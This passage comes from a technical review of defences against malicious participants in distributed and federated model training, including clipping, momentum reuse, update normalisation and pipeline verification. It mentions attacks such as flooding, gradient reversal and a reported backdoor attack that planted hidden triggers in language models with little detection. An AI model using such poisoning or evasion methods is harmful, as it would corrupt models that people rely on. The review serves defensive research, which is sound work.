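Attackers therefore have a majority in 3.2% of rounds, and the chance of at least one such round in the first 100 is 96%. A tie can also break a median that averages the middle pair. If two workers send ordinary values and two send enormous ones, the middle pair contains one of each, so its average is also enormous. Counting ties, attackers could break this kind of median in a quarter of all rounds.

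The risk falls quickly as the server samples more clients. If it samples 100 clients from a very large population, attackers outnumber honest clients in fewer than one round in ten million when a quarter of the population is malicious, and in about one round in 60 when 40% is.

If attackers are the majority in even one round, they can send huge gradients and move the model as far as they like. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, found only one earlier analysis of robust training with sampled clients. That analysis required each round to include at least three times as many participants as there were attackers, which means 15 of the 20 workers in this example.

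### Clipping the change in the gradient

Malinovsky and colleagues limit what a majority can do in a single round. Their server keeps a running estimate g of the gradient and moves the model from x to x′ = x − γg, where γ is the learning rate. Each sampled worker then computes its gradient at both x and x′, on the same examples, and sends the difference. The server clips these differences, combines them with a robust rule and adds the result to g:

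g ← g + Agg(clip(∇fᵢ(x′) − ∇fᵢ(x))), with threshold λ = α‖x′ − x‖

The threshold is α times the distance the model has just moved. If the loss is smooth, with curvature at most L, the gradient can change by at most L times that distance, so with α = L the server never shortens an honest difference.

For example, the loss x² has gradient 2x and curvature 2. With a learning rate of 0.03, a step from x = 5 moves the model by 0.3 to 4.7, and the gradient falls from 10 to 9.4. The change in gradient is −0.6, which is exactly at the limit of curvature times distance moved, 2 × 0.3. If all the sampled workers were malicious, they could at most send +0.6 and raise the estimate to 10.6. The next step would take the model to 4.38 instead of 4.42. A limit on whole gradients would have to be at least 10 to leave honest gradients unclipped, and would let the same attackers reverse the step completely.

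Since the model moves by γg, the threshold is a fixed fraction of g's length, here 6%. If the robust rule never returns a vector longer than its longest input, attackers can turn g by at most about 3.4 degrees per round. They would need at least 27 rounds in the majority to turn it by 90 degrees.

These errors stay in g, so in each round the server has a small probability p of replacing the whole estimate. To do this, it asks a larger group of workers for full gradients and combines them into a new estimate. The group must include at least 11 of the 20 workers so that attackers can't dominate it. If p is 0.01, an average of 100 rounds pass between replacements, and attackers have a majority in about three of those rounds.

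Malinovsky and colleagues prove that the squared length of the gradient falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, down to a floor that depends on how much the honest workers' data differ. This holds even if the server samples only one worker in each ordinary round. However, the largest learning rate the proof allows shrinks roughly in proportion to p, and at p = 0.01 it is well under a hundredth of 1/L, a common learning rate for gradient descent.

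Workers can also compress their differences to save bandwidth, which makes the threshold harder to set. One method sends a random 1% of the entries, multiplied by 100 to keep the result correct on average. The compressed difference can be up to 100 times as long as the original, so a threshold that never clips an honest message has to be 100 times as high. A malicious majority can then send messages 100 times as long without being clipped.

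### The shift-back attack

To test the method, Malinovsky and colleagues designed an attack that exploits sampling. The attackers behave honestly until they have a majority in a round, so a server that looked for persistent misbehaviour would detect very little. Once they have a majority, each sends a vector based on the gap between the current model and the starting one, to return the model to its start.

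They trained a logistic regression classifier with 15 honest and 5 malicious workers, sampling four per round as in the example above. The server averaged the workers' vectors in pairs and took the coordinate-wise median of the results. Without clipping, the model stayed near its starting point because each malicious majority undid its progress. With clipping, it converged to the exact solution, and the error shrank by a steady factor. Sampling with clipping also took less total computation than using all 20 workers in every round, which keeps attackers in the minority and makes clipping unnecessary.

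The multiplier was easy to set in this test, because training converged at every value tested, although poor choices slowed it down. But every worker had the whole dataset and the loss was bowl-shaped, so the gradient differences sent by honest workers were unlikely to exceed the threshold. The attack was also designed to expose the weakness of the unclipped method. Malinovsky and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks could do more damage to the clipped method.

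They therefore also tested neural networks on MNIST digits, with 20 clients that held different data, five of them malicious. Methods that rely on gradient differences tend to work poorly for deep networks, so they used a simpler version based on worker momentum:

g ← g + Agg(clip(mᵢ − g)), with the same kind of threshold

Here mᵢ is the momentum that client i sends. Clipping did at least as well as no clipping against wrong labels, corrupted gradients and the *A Little Is Enough* attack. Without clipping, neither of the two tested aggregation rules withstood the shift-back attack.

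This version has no convergence proof, and the argument from smoothness doesn't apply to it. In the original method, each worker compares its own gradients at two nearby models. The simpler version compares a client's momentum with the group's previous estimate, so the difference also includes the client's noise and what is unusual about its data, neither of which shrinks when training takes smaller steps.

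With a learning rate of 0.01 and a multiplier of 10, for example, the threshold is a tenth of g's length. If an honest client's momentum differs from g by half that length, clipping removes four fifths of its correction. The threshold also limits how fast g can grow, to at most 1% per round with a multiplier of 1. If an attack moved the model to a place where honest gradients were ten times as large, g would need about 230 rounds to match them, so this clipping could slow recovery considerably.

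### The cost without attackers, and an alternative

In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2026, first released in September 2025), Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada found that the momentum version can perform poorly when nobody is attacking. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest clients, half of them taking part in each round. Throughout training, the clipped method had the lowest accuracy and highest loss of the four methods they compared, whether or not the clients held similar data. They attribute this to the bias that clipping introduces.

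Tuning may explain part of the gap. The experiments used clipping settings of 1, 10 and 100. A high enough setting would switch clipping off and turn the method into an ordinary average of momenta, which would remove the drawback of clipping but also its protection.

Their alternative is to keep attackers in the minority by reusing old messages. The server stores the latest momentum from every client and, in each round, applies the robust rule to all the stored momenta, including those from clients it didn't sample. If a fifth of all clients are malicious, a fifth of the rule's inputs are too, whichever clients the server samples.

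Old momentum becomes less accurate as the model moves, so the server gradually shrinks it. If each client takes part with probability p, its stored momentum m changes in every round as follows:

m ← (1 − αp)m + αg if the client takes part

m ← (1 − αp)m if it doesn't

Here g is the client's new gradient and α is the weight of new gradients. With α = 0.5 and p = 0.1, momentum loses 5% of its length per round, so 60% remains after ten rounds without an update. Shrinking momentum by the same factor whether or not a client takes part avoids some of the randomness that sampling would add.

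The tests with attackers had 25 clients, five of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, each client had only a 10% chance of taking part in each round, which gives attackers a majority in about 7% of rounds. The server combined the updates by centred clipping, but that also needs an honest majority. Ordinary gradient descent and momentum both collapsed in the first epoch, or pass through the data.

Clipping the differences prevented this immediate collapse, as Malinovsky and colleagues intended. However, the method was less accurate than delayed momentum, and when clients held different data, its accuracy varied widely between runs and it sometimes failed completely. Delayed momentum was the most accurate in most settings. It also beat ordinary momentum when there were no attackers, probably because every client's data influenced every step.

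It did poorly with some other aggregation rules, and its guarantee covers far fewer attackers than the experiments did. In an example from Otsuka and colleagues, with a typical rule and nearly identical client data, the guarantee covers fewer than one malicious client in 500, compared with one in five in the tests. Otsuka and colleagues leave attacks designed specifically against stored momentum to future work.

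As with FedRecover, the server has to store a separate vector for each client, which rules out secure aggregation. For a seven-million-parameter model and ten million phones, these vectors would take up 280 terabytes. A server that clips differences needs only the current estimate and the distance the model has moved.

Otsuka and colleagues also object that the version of clipping with a proof needs large batches or full gradients, which are impractical for deep learning. Malinovskii, the clipping method's first author, restates the method in a doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), and includes an analysis that does not use full-batch gradients.

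### Applying each gradient on arrival

Synchronous training is only as fast as its slowest worker. If three workers need one second to compute a gradient and a fourth needs 100, the server gets four gradients every 100 seconds. In asynchronous training, the server applies each gradient on arrival and immediately sends that worker the updated model, so it gets about 300 gradients in the same time.

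The slow worker's gradient is then badly out of date, because the model has changed about 300 times since it started. *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (2026) shows that clipping helps with such delays even when every worker is honest. At any moment, the model differs from an idealised version without delays by at most n gradient steps, where n is the number of workers. If clipping limits every gradient to length c and the learning rate is η, that gap is at most nηc. With four workers, η = 0.01 and c = 1, the gap is at most 0.04, however slow the slowest worker is.

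Without rounds, attackers can gain influence by sending more gradients than anyone else. Clipping limits the norm of each gradient but not how many a client can send, so a hostile client that sends clipped gradients ten times as often as an honest one has ten times the influence. It can easily send them faster because it doesn't have to compute real gradients.

### Soft throttling

In *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (September 2026), Otsuka and colleagues, a larger team that includes all three researchers behind delayed momentum, propose giving less weight to clients that send often. A round lasts until every client has sent at least one gradient. Each client's first gradient in a round has weight 1/n, and its later ones have weights 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, where q is greater than 1. However many messages a client sends, their total weight is less than

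1/n + 1/(q − 1)

With 20 clients and q = 1.5, a client's successive gradients get weights of 0.05, 0.67, 0.44, 0.30 and so on, which total at most 2.05. Five attackers who flood the server therefore have a combined weight of at most 10.25. Fifteen honest clients who send two gradients each have a combined weight of 10.75, which is just enough to outweigh the attackers if all the gradients have the same length. The limit is fairly loose because a client's second gradient counts about 13 times as much as its first. A higher q tightens the limit but wastes more of the fast clients' work.

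The weights help only if the server also limits the length of each message. It clips repeated gradients to a fixed length and applies centred clipping to first arrivals, using a reference based on the previous round. Otsuka and colleagues prove that some such reference is necessary. Suppose the server applied a fixed rule f to each gradient and averaged the results. When all the honest clients send the same vector a, a robust method must return a, whatever the attacker sends. If the attacker also sends a, the average is f(a), so f(a) = a. This holds for every a, so f changes nothing and the method is plain averaging, which isn't robust.

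When the round ends, the server sends everyone the current model and discards any unfinished calculations. Each client's first gradient in the next round is then computed on the same model, so the server can treat these gradients much like a synchronous group. The algorithm sets no time limit on a round, so a hostile client could keep one open by sending nothing while the weights of honest gradients shrank towards zero. An operator would need to drop silent clients after a while.

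The convergence proof measures progress in effective steps, which count each gradient by its weight. The slowest part of the error shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many effective steps. Apart from constants, the squared length of the gradient also has a floor of

(cδσ² + G²b²/(q − 1)²) · θ

Here b is the number of attackers, δ is their share of the clients, σ measures the noise in honest gradients, and c depends on the aggregation rule. G is the maximum norm of an honest gradient, and θ is the number of rounds divided by the number of effective steps.

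With five attackers and q = 1.5, the second term in the brackets is 100G². For 20 clients, θ is at least about 0.024, so the floor is at least 2.4G². The proof already assumes that no gradient is longer than G, so the guarantee adds nothing at this setting. If θ were 1, q would need to be about 17 to reduce that term to a tenth of G². The case for soft throttling at low values of q therefore depends on experiments.

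Otsuka and colleagues trained a small MNIST classifier with five attackers, using q = 1.1 and q = 1.5. In the flooding tests, the attackers sent random vectors of length 10, which made up 33% to 94% of all messages. Soft throttling kept accuracy high throughout, while several earlier asynchronous defences lost much of theirs. Without an attack, soft throttling reached 99.2% accuracy at its best settings, about the same as the best of those defences.

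It did much worse when attackers sent the average honest gradient, reversed and multiplied by six. Accuracy fell to about 60%, compared with 96.0% and 94.0% for two methods that use momentum. Clipping probably contributed, because honest gradients are noisy and only part of their clipped length points in a useful direction. The reversed average is much less noisy, so nearly all of its length points the wrong way. If 0.3 of each clipped honest gradient is useful and a third of the messages come from attackers, the average progress is ⅔ × 0.3 − ⅓ × 1 = −0.13. Otsuka and colleagues expect that adding momentum and tuning the clipping threshold would help, but they didn't test this.

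Soft throttling also sped up training without attackers. On a least-squares problem with 40 workers and clipping turned off, its final error was roughly 20 to 50 times smaller than that of standard asynchronous training after the same number of gradients. The gain came from the falling weights, which allowed a higher learning rate.

### Clipping on the attacked machines

Clipping can work with a plain average and no server if attackers corrupt only the machines' gradients. Yu and Kar (2022), in *Secure Distributed Optimization Under Gradient Attacks*, study networks in which each machine, or agent, communicates only with its neighbours. An attacker might make an agent's gradients arbitrary by tampering with a sensor or inserting false data, but the agent still follows the training procedure. As with poisoned data, the agent does the clipping, so the attacker can't skip it.

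In Yu and Kar's method, CLIP-VRG, each agent keeps a running average of its gradients to reduce noise, clips that average and uses it to take a step. It then averages its model with those of its neighbours. The clipping threshold falls on a fixed schedule, which is safe because Yu and Kar assume that one model minimises the loss of every unattacked agent, so honest gradients shrink to zero as training approaches that model.

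They prove that every agent reaches the exact optimum as long as the attacked share ρ satisfies

ρ < 1/(1 + κ)

The condition number κ is the loss's highest curvature L divided by its lowest curvature μ. A round bowl has κ = 1, and a long, narrow valley has a high κ. For κ = 9 the limit is 1/10, so fewer than 10% of agents can be under attack.

Comparing the effects of honest and attacked agents gives the same limit. At distance D from the optimum, honest gradients can be as long as LD, so the threshold must be at least LD to leave them all unchanged. In the flattest direction, an honest agent may pull towards the optimum with strength only μD, while an attacked agent can push away with strength LD. Training makes progress if (1 − ρ)μD > ρLD, or ρ < 1/(1 + κ). With κ = 9 and 100 agents, ten attacked agents push with a total strength of 10 × 9 = 90, in units of μD, and the 90 honest agents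 pull with a total of 90, so they cancel.

Yu and Kar call the limit tight, but their example covers only κ = 1. If half the agents have the loss x² and the other half have (x − 1)², no method can tell which half is under attack, so no method can withstand an attack on half the agents. The example leaves open whether some method could withstand attacks on more than 10% of the agents when κ = 9. A median might, if the agents had similar data.

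The limit is severe for ill-conditioned problems. Otsuka and colleagues' least-squares problem had a condition number of about 1,900, for which CLIP-VRG's guarantee would hold only if attackers controlled no more than 0.05% of agents. The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

CLIP-VRG also converges slowly. At best, its excess loss after t steps falls almost in proportion to t^(−1/3), compared with nearly 1/t for ordinary methods without an attack. Reducing the excess loss tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as many steps, rather than about ten times as many. The longest possible step also shrinks almost in proportion to 1/t, so undoing a given displacement takes about ten times as many steps at step 10,000 as at step 1,000.

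In the paper's largest test of CLIP-VRG, 625 agents on a grid estimated 625 values, such as local temperatures, and each agent could measure only nearby values. An attacker corrupted the gradients of 100 agents, which was below the limit of about 117 agents for a κ of about 4.35. CLIP-VRG's error fell towards zero, while undefended training diverged.

Yu and Kar also trained simple classifiers with CLIP-VRG. With 25 of 100 agents under attack, just below the limit of 26%, the classifier distinguished pullovers from coats as accurately as without an attack. With 3 of 15 under attack, the classifier for cats and dogs came close to its accuracy without an attack but needed more training steps. The attacked agents received the same false gradient at every step, and Yu and Kar compared CLIP-VRG only with undefended training, so these tests don't show how it would cope with an attacker who adapts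 or how it would compare with other defences.

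## Open language-model training runs with normalised contributions

BTARD, the volunteer protocol with random checks, can check a peer's gradient by recomputing it because every peer must do exactly its assigned calculation. Some newer projects let peers choose how much data to process and how to tune their training, and pay them for useful results. Recomputing a peer's work would prove little in these projects, so they score each update by its effect on the model and scale the updates to equal length before averaging.

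*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter language model trained over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own currency. The paper warns that a participant could send an update so large that including it once would disrupt the average, before the scoring system had lowered that participant's score.

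### How Templar-1B chose its peers

The scoring system, Gauntlet, relies on validators, participants who put their own money at stake. To score an update Δ, a validator applies it to the model w and measures how far the loss L falls on a random batch of data:

score = L(w) − L(w − βΔ)

Here β scales the trial step. A harmful update gets a negative score. Scores vary widely between rounds, and the validators could test only five peers per round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the tested peers against one another and keeps a long-term rating for each, similar to player ratings in online games.

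A peer could earn a good rating by copying someone else's update. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of data and checks whether the peer's update helps more on that portion than on other data. It then multiplies the peer's rating by a running average of the results. Quicker checks catch late or malformed updates and peers whose models have drifted from the shared one. Each failure of these checks multiplies the running average by 0.75, so five failures cut it to 24% of its earlier value.

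In each round, the 15 peers with the best scores get equal weight in the average and the rest get none. This removes a peer that keeps misbehaving, but it is slow to respond to a first offence. An attacker can build up a high rating and then send one harmful update. If no validator tests the attacker in that round, the update goes into the average. A failed test lowers the attacker's rating only slightly if it was built up over many rounds.

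The score also appears not to depend on an update's length, because the validator in the published algorithm keeps only the sign of each entry before applying the update. Multiplying an update by 1,000 therefore doesn't change its score. Lidin and colleagues write that badly scaled updates often score poorly. That would be true under the formula above, but not under the sign-based version.

### Dividing by the norm, averaging and taking the sign

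Templar-1B's peers compress their updates before sending them. Each peer adds its new gradient to a running total, re-expresses the total as a sum of waves, much as JPEG compression does with an image, and sends only the largest components. It keeps the remainder for later rounds. The system then combines the 15 compressed vectors q in four steps:

1. Divide each vector by its own norm, q ← q/‖q‖, so that all have length 1.
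2. Average them.
3. Convert the average back into one value per parameter.
4. Replace each value with its sign, +1 or −1, and multiply by the learning rate α to get the step.

Taking the sign makes every parameter move by α, so the whole step has a length of about 34,600α in a model this size, regardless of what contributors send. One huge update therefore can't move the model far.

Without the division in the first step, one peer could still choose the direction of the update. Suppose 14 honest peers send 1 for some parameter and the fifteenth sends −15. The sum is −1, so the parameter takes a full step the wrong way. Taking the sign has the same weakness as clipping only the average, because both limit how far the model moves only after the attacker has outweighed everyone else.

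Dividing each peer's contribution by its norm gives all contributions the same length. In this one-parameter example, the attacker's −15 becomes −1 and the average is 13/15. The sign of that average is +1, so the model takes the same step it would have taken without the attacker. Clipping each peer's contribution without taking the sign of the average would have shortened the step slightly.

Honest peers rarely agree on every entry, and an attacker can reverse more entries where they disagree. Suppose, ignoring compression, that each honest vector has 10,000 entries of size 0.01, giving it length 1. Where all 14 honest peers agree, their values add up to 0.14, and an attacker whose vector also has length 1 can reverse about 50 such entries. Where they split eight to six, the total is only 0.02, and the attacker can reverse nearly 2,500. Taking the sign then turns each narrow reversal into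 a full step. The damage is still limited, because these are the parameters on which the honest peers agreed least.

This design should also help the model recover from an attack. Each peer's running total contains only its own gradients, so a hostile update doesn't directly contaminate the honest peers' totals the way a spike contaminates AdamW's averages. Once the attacker has gone, it affects the next step only through the changes it made to the model. Honest and hostile steps are the same length at the same learning rate, so honest steps can undo a few bad ones about as quickly as the attacker made them.

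There is little evidence that normalisation works as a defence. Lidin and colleagues report that it "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers" in practice, and that it did not affect convergence in a simulation where every peer cooperated. The first claim rests on observation, and they give no attack sizes or loss curves comparing training under attack with and without normalisation.

Their published simulations test the scoring instead. A peer that processed 800,000 tokens (word fragments) per round earned a higher rating than one that processed 400,000, and a peer three rounds out of date fell behind. The finished model and a conventionally trained one both scored 51.0% on a sentence-completion test. Strangers can evidently train a useful model this way, but the result provides little evidence of how the system would handle a deliberate large-norm attack.

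### The median norm in Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used Gauntlet for a much larger run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 peers took part over the whole run, each expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Peers trained for 30 AdamW steps, which took about 20 minutes, before sending the compressed change in their parameters.

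Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, compares the resulting model to a standard language model from 2023 or 2024. The run's model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

Covenant-72B scales updates relative to their median norm, the middle length in the round. The run has no sign step. Peers average the updates and subtract the result from the model, so the average's length determines how far the model moves. Scaling every update to length 1 would discard that information.

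The paper describes the normalisation in one sentence and gives no formula. The most natural reading is that every update is rescaled to the median length, though the wording could also mean that only updates longer than the median are shortened. Suppose five peers send updates of length 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1,000, so the median is 4.

| Rule | Lengths afterwards | Longest update's share of the total | Shortest update's share |
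|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1,000 | 98.6% | 0.2% |
| Divide each by its own norm (Templar-1B) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Scale all to the median | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20% | 20% |
| Shorten only those above the median | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 23.5% | 11.8% |

Raising the 1,000 to a million would change nothing under the last three rules. If the attacker instead sent an update of near-zero length, the median would fall to 3 and the model would move a little less. As long as attackers are a minority, the median stays between the shortest and longest honest lengths. Unlike a fixed threshold, it also falls as honest updates shrink during training.

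Giving every update the same length does not change the direction of an attacker's update. If only 0.3 of each honest update's length is useful, as in the soft throttling example, the useful parts of 13 honest updates add up to 3.9, and four attackers pushing the opposite way would outweigh them with a total of 4. The attackers would first have to get past Gauntlet's scoring.

Scaling may also interfere with the compression. Each peer sends only 64 of every 4,096 entries and saves the rest for later rounds. In the paper's equations, the peer subtracts the full values it sent from what it saves, regardless of any later scaling. If scaling halves an honest update, the other half is neither applied nor saved.

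The *Covenant-72B* paper does not measure any attack or include a comparison run without the scaling. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round and 16.9 contributed, although the run had room for 20 contributors. Gauntlet therefore probably rejected some updates even when places were free. But the paper groups failed checks, suspected copying and poor quality together, so nobody can tell from these figures how many peers were hostile or whether any sent an oversized update.

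### What equal weight costs

Giving every update the same length makes sense if honest updates should have similar lengths. Lidin and colleagues assume this for Templar-1B because its peers draw random samples from the same public dataset. It would be a poor assumption for phones whose owners type in different languages, because rare data produces long updates. Normalisation, like clipping, would weaken those updates.

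Normalisation also lengthens small updates, whereas clipping leaves them unchanged. If a Covenant-72B peer finished only three of its 30 local steps, its update might be about a tenth of the usual length. Scaling it to the median length would multiply the update and its noise by about ten. A peer that sent a tiny random vector would also get full weight. Shortening only the updates above the median would avoid both problems, but would give a long hostile update a slightly larger share of the aggregate.

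Normalised updates all have the same length, but those from peers that process more data can be more useful. Suppose the useful part of a gradient has length 1, and the noise, at right angles to it, has length 2. Processing twice as much data cuts the noise to about 1.41. Dividing by the norm then leaves a useful part of 0.58, compared with 0.45 for the noisier gradient. Weighting updates by the amount of data would reward the extra work further, but peers could then lie about the amount.

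Once every update counts equally, an attacker gains influence mainly by controlling more peers. Eight of Templar-1B's 15 places would be a majority. Gauntlet discourages people from splitting their computers among many identities by paying each peer in proportion to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. For example, a peer ten points above the lowest earns 100 units, while ten peers one point above it earn 10 between them. This should discourage splitting by people who want the money, but it will do less to deter someone willing to lose money to damage the model.

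Templar-1B also relied on a single validator, the one with the most money at stake, to supply the list of 15 peers and the checkpoints that newcomers started from. An attacker who controlled that validator could fill the list with its own peers or hand out a corrupted model, and normalising updates would not prevent either attack.

Backdoors are another gap, because planting one doesn't require a large update. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, 2026) reports a research attack in which one participant in geographically distributed training planted hidden triggers in language models. The triggers worked 80% of the time without reducing the model's ordinary performance, and detection caught only 7% of cases. Gauntlet's loss test would probably accept such an update, because it measures performance on ordinary text.

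### Peers that hold different layers

Covenant-72B needed powerful peers because each one held the whole model. Pipeline parallelism lets smaller computers take part by giving each one a few consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage receives activations, the numbers computed by the layers before it, and sends its own activations to the next stage. In the backward pass, gradients travel through the stages in reverse.

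Workers don't average the messages they pass between pipeline stages, so a norm bound has no average to protect. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give two reasons why defences from federated learning don't carry over. With a single pipeline, only one worker computes each stage's output, so the next worker has nothing to compare it with. Each stage also depends on the one before, so honest workers compute on corrupted inputs and pass the errors on. If a project runs several copies of each stage, the copies do average their gradients or parameters, and a norm bound can protect that average, but the messages between stages still need a separate check.

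Running every calculation twice would provide one, but would take half of the available computing power. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, propose a cheaper statistical check. All messages pass through trusted verifiers, which keep running averages of the activations and gradients at each stage. A verifier measures how far each new message lies from the running average in four ways, including the average difference per entry and the share of entries with the opposite sign. It flags the message if

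|deviation − median| ≥ k · (Q₃ − Q₁)

The median and the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃ come from recent honest deviations. If the median is 1.0, the quartiles are 0.9 and 1.1, and k is 1.5, the verifier flags any deviation of 1.3 or more. It adjusts k to keep false alarms rare, for example below 1%. Five violations, or a single deviation more than 100 times the threshold, lead to a ban. A worker can clear one violation with 100 clean steps, which protects honest workers from bans over occasional anomalies.

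The main tests used a 600-million-parameter model with 16 stages and eight workers per stage. Two workers in each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the attackers were active at once. The verifiers collected their statistics during 1,000 steps with honest workers, and the runs lasted 5,000 steps.

| Attack | Final loss, no verification | Final loss, SENTINEL | Average steps until ban |
|---|---|---|---|
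| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 6.5 |
| Activations reversed | 4.11 | 3.82 | 6.4 |
| Gradients 100 steps out of date | 10.16 | 3.83 | 7.3 |
| Gradients reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | Never banned |
| Signs of gradient entries flipped with 1% probability | 3.98 | 3.99 | Never banned |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 4.17 | 3.95 | 230 |

A model guessing uniformly among the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would get a loss of 11.76, so the zeros destroyed training completely. SENTINEL prevented nearly all the damage from the worst attacks by banning the attackers within a few steps.

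The verifiers missed reversed gradients entirely. A norm bound would miss them too, because reversing a gradient doesn't change its length. The verifiers did catch reversed activations, probably because activations have a stable average, while gradient entries vary around zero and look much the same with their signs reversed.

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that attackers who stay below a fixed threshold can shift the final result only by an amount proportional to that threshold. They call the effect of undetected attacks negligible, but that seems to understate it, because the missed attacks in the table raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.17. In the 10,000-step hardware tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, which used different models and data, a gap of about 0.1 corresponded to thousands of training steps.

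The method also requires an honest majority in every stage, which the tests guaranteed by placing exactly two attackers among the eight workers in each stage. If the organisers had assigned the same total number of attackers to stages at random, the chance of at least one stage lacking an honest majority would have been about 90%. At 99% confidence, the paper's formula for random assignment allows for no attackers unless each stage has at least 16 workers.

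Another limit is that false alarms rose sharply when more than 60% of the attackers acted together. Detection held up at or below that share. An attacker who knew the method and imitated the running average did not succeed.

SENTINEL relies on other defences to protect the averaging between copies of a stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined it with Krum and Bulyan and found no significant effect on convergence. The attackers in that test tampered only with messages between stages, so the test shows that the defences are compatible, but not how they perform when attackers target both the messages and the averaging.

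### Newer open runs

Pluralis Research, the company behind SENTINEL, ran a public pipeline-parallel training project from 14 May to 23 June 2026. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe how 330 contributor machines, most with consumer GPUs, helped train the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens. The company itself ran the first and last of the seven pipeline stages and all the machines that computed averages.

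Ordinary clipping needs the norm of the whole gradient, so every stage would have to wait for the others at each step. Pluralis-8B clips each stage separately. Dividing the usual limit of 1 equally among seven stages gives each a limit of 1/√7, or about 0.378, because squared norms add. The last stage gets twice that, 0.756, because its gradients are consistently larger. If every stage reached its limit, the whole gradient would have a norm of about 1.2, slightly above the usual limit.

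This clipping protects against instability more than against attackers, because each worker clips its own gradient and a hostile worker can skip that step. It also only partly protects honest workers from a hostile neighbour. With 16 workers in a stage, each adds up the gradients from about 128 text sequences before clipping. One corrupted message could dominate that sum, and clipping would then shrink the honest part along with the hostile part.

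Workers in the same stage take their own optimiser steps and average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, weighting each worker by the number of sequences it processed. The main protection against hostile parameters is control over who joins. A central service checks that new workers run an unmodified copy of the software and issues them short-lived credentials, which it can decline to renew. The averaging step has no norm bound, so it would not limit how far an attacker that fooled the software check could pull the other workers' parameters.

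Avraham and colleagues tested faults and departures, not attacks. When many contributors left at once near step 40,000, the loss was disturbed but recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. This is weak evidence about recovery from an attack, because departures remove useful contributions without adding harmful ones.

Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained in an open competition that didn't average participants' updates. The competition ran on the same part of Bittensor as Covenant-72B, from 2 June to 10 August 2026. Participants trained challengers from the best model so far, and a challenger replaced that model only if it showed a statistically robust reduction in loss. The norm of an update doesn't matter under this rule, because a large change that damages the model is rejected. The rule is wasteful because only 203 of 2,163 challenges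 succeeded and the work behind the others never entered the model. An attacker could also hide a backdoor in a challenger that predicts text better.
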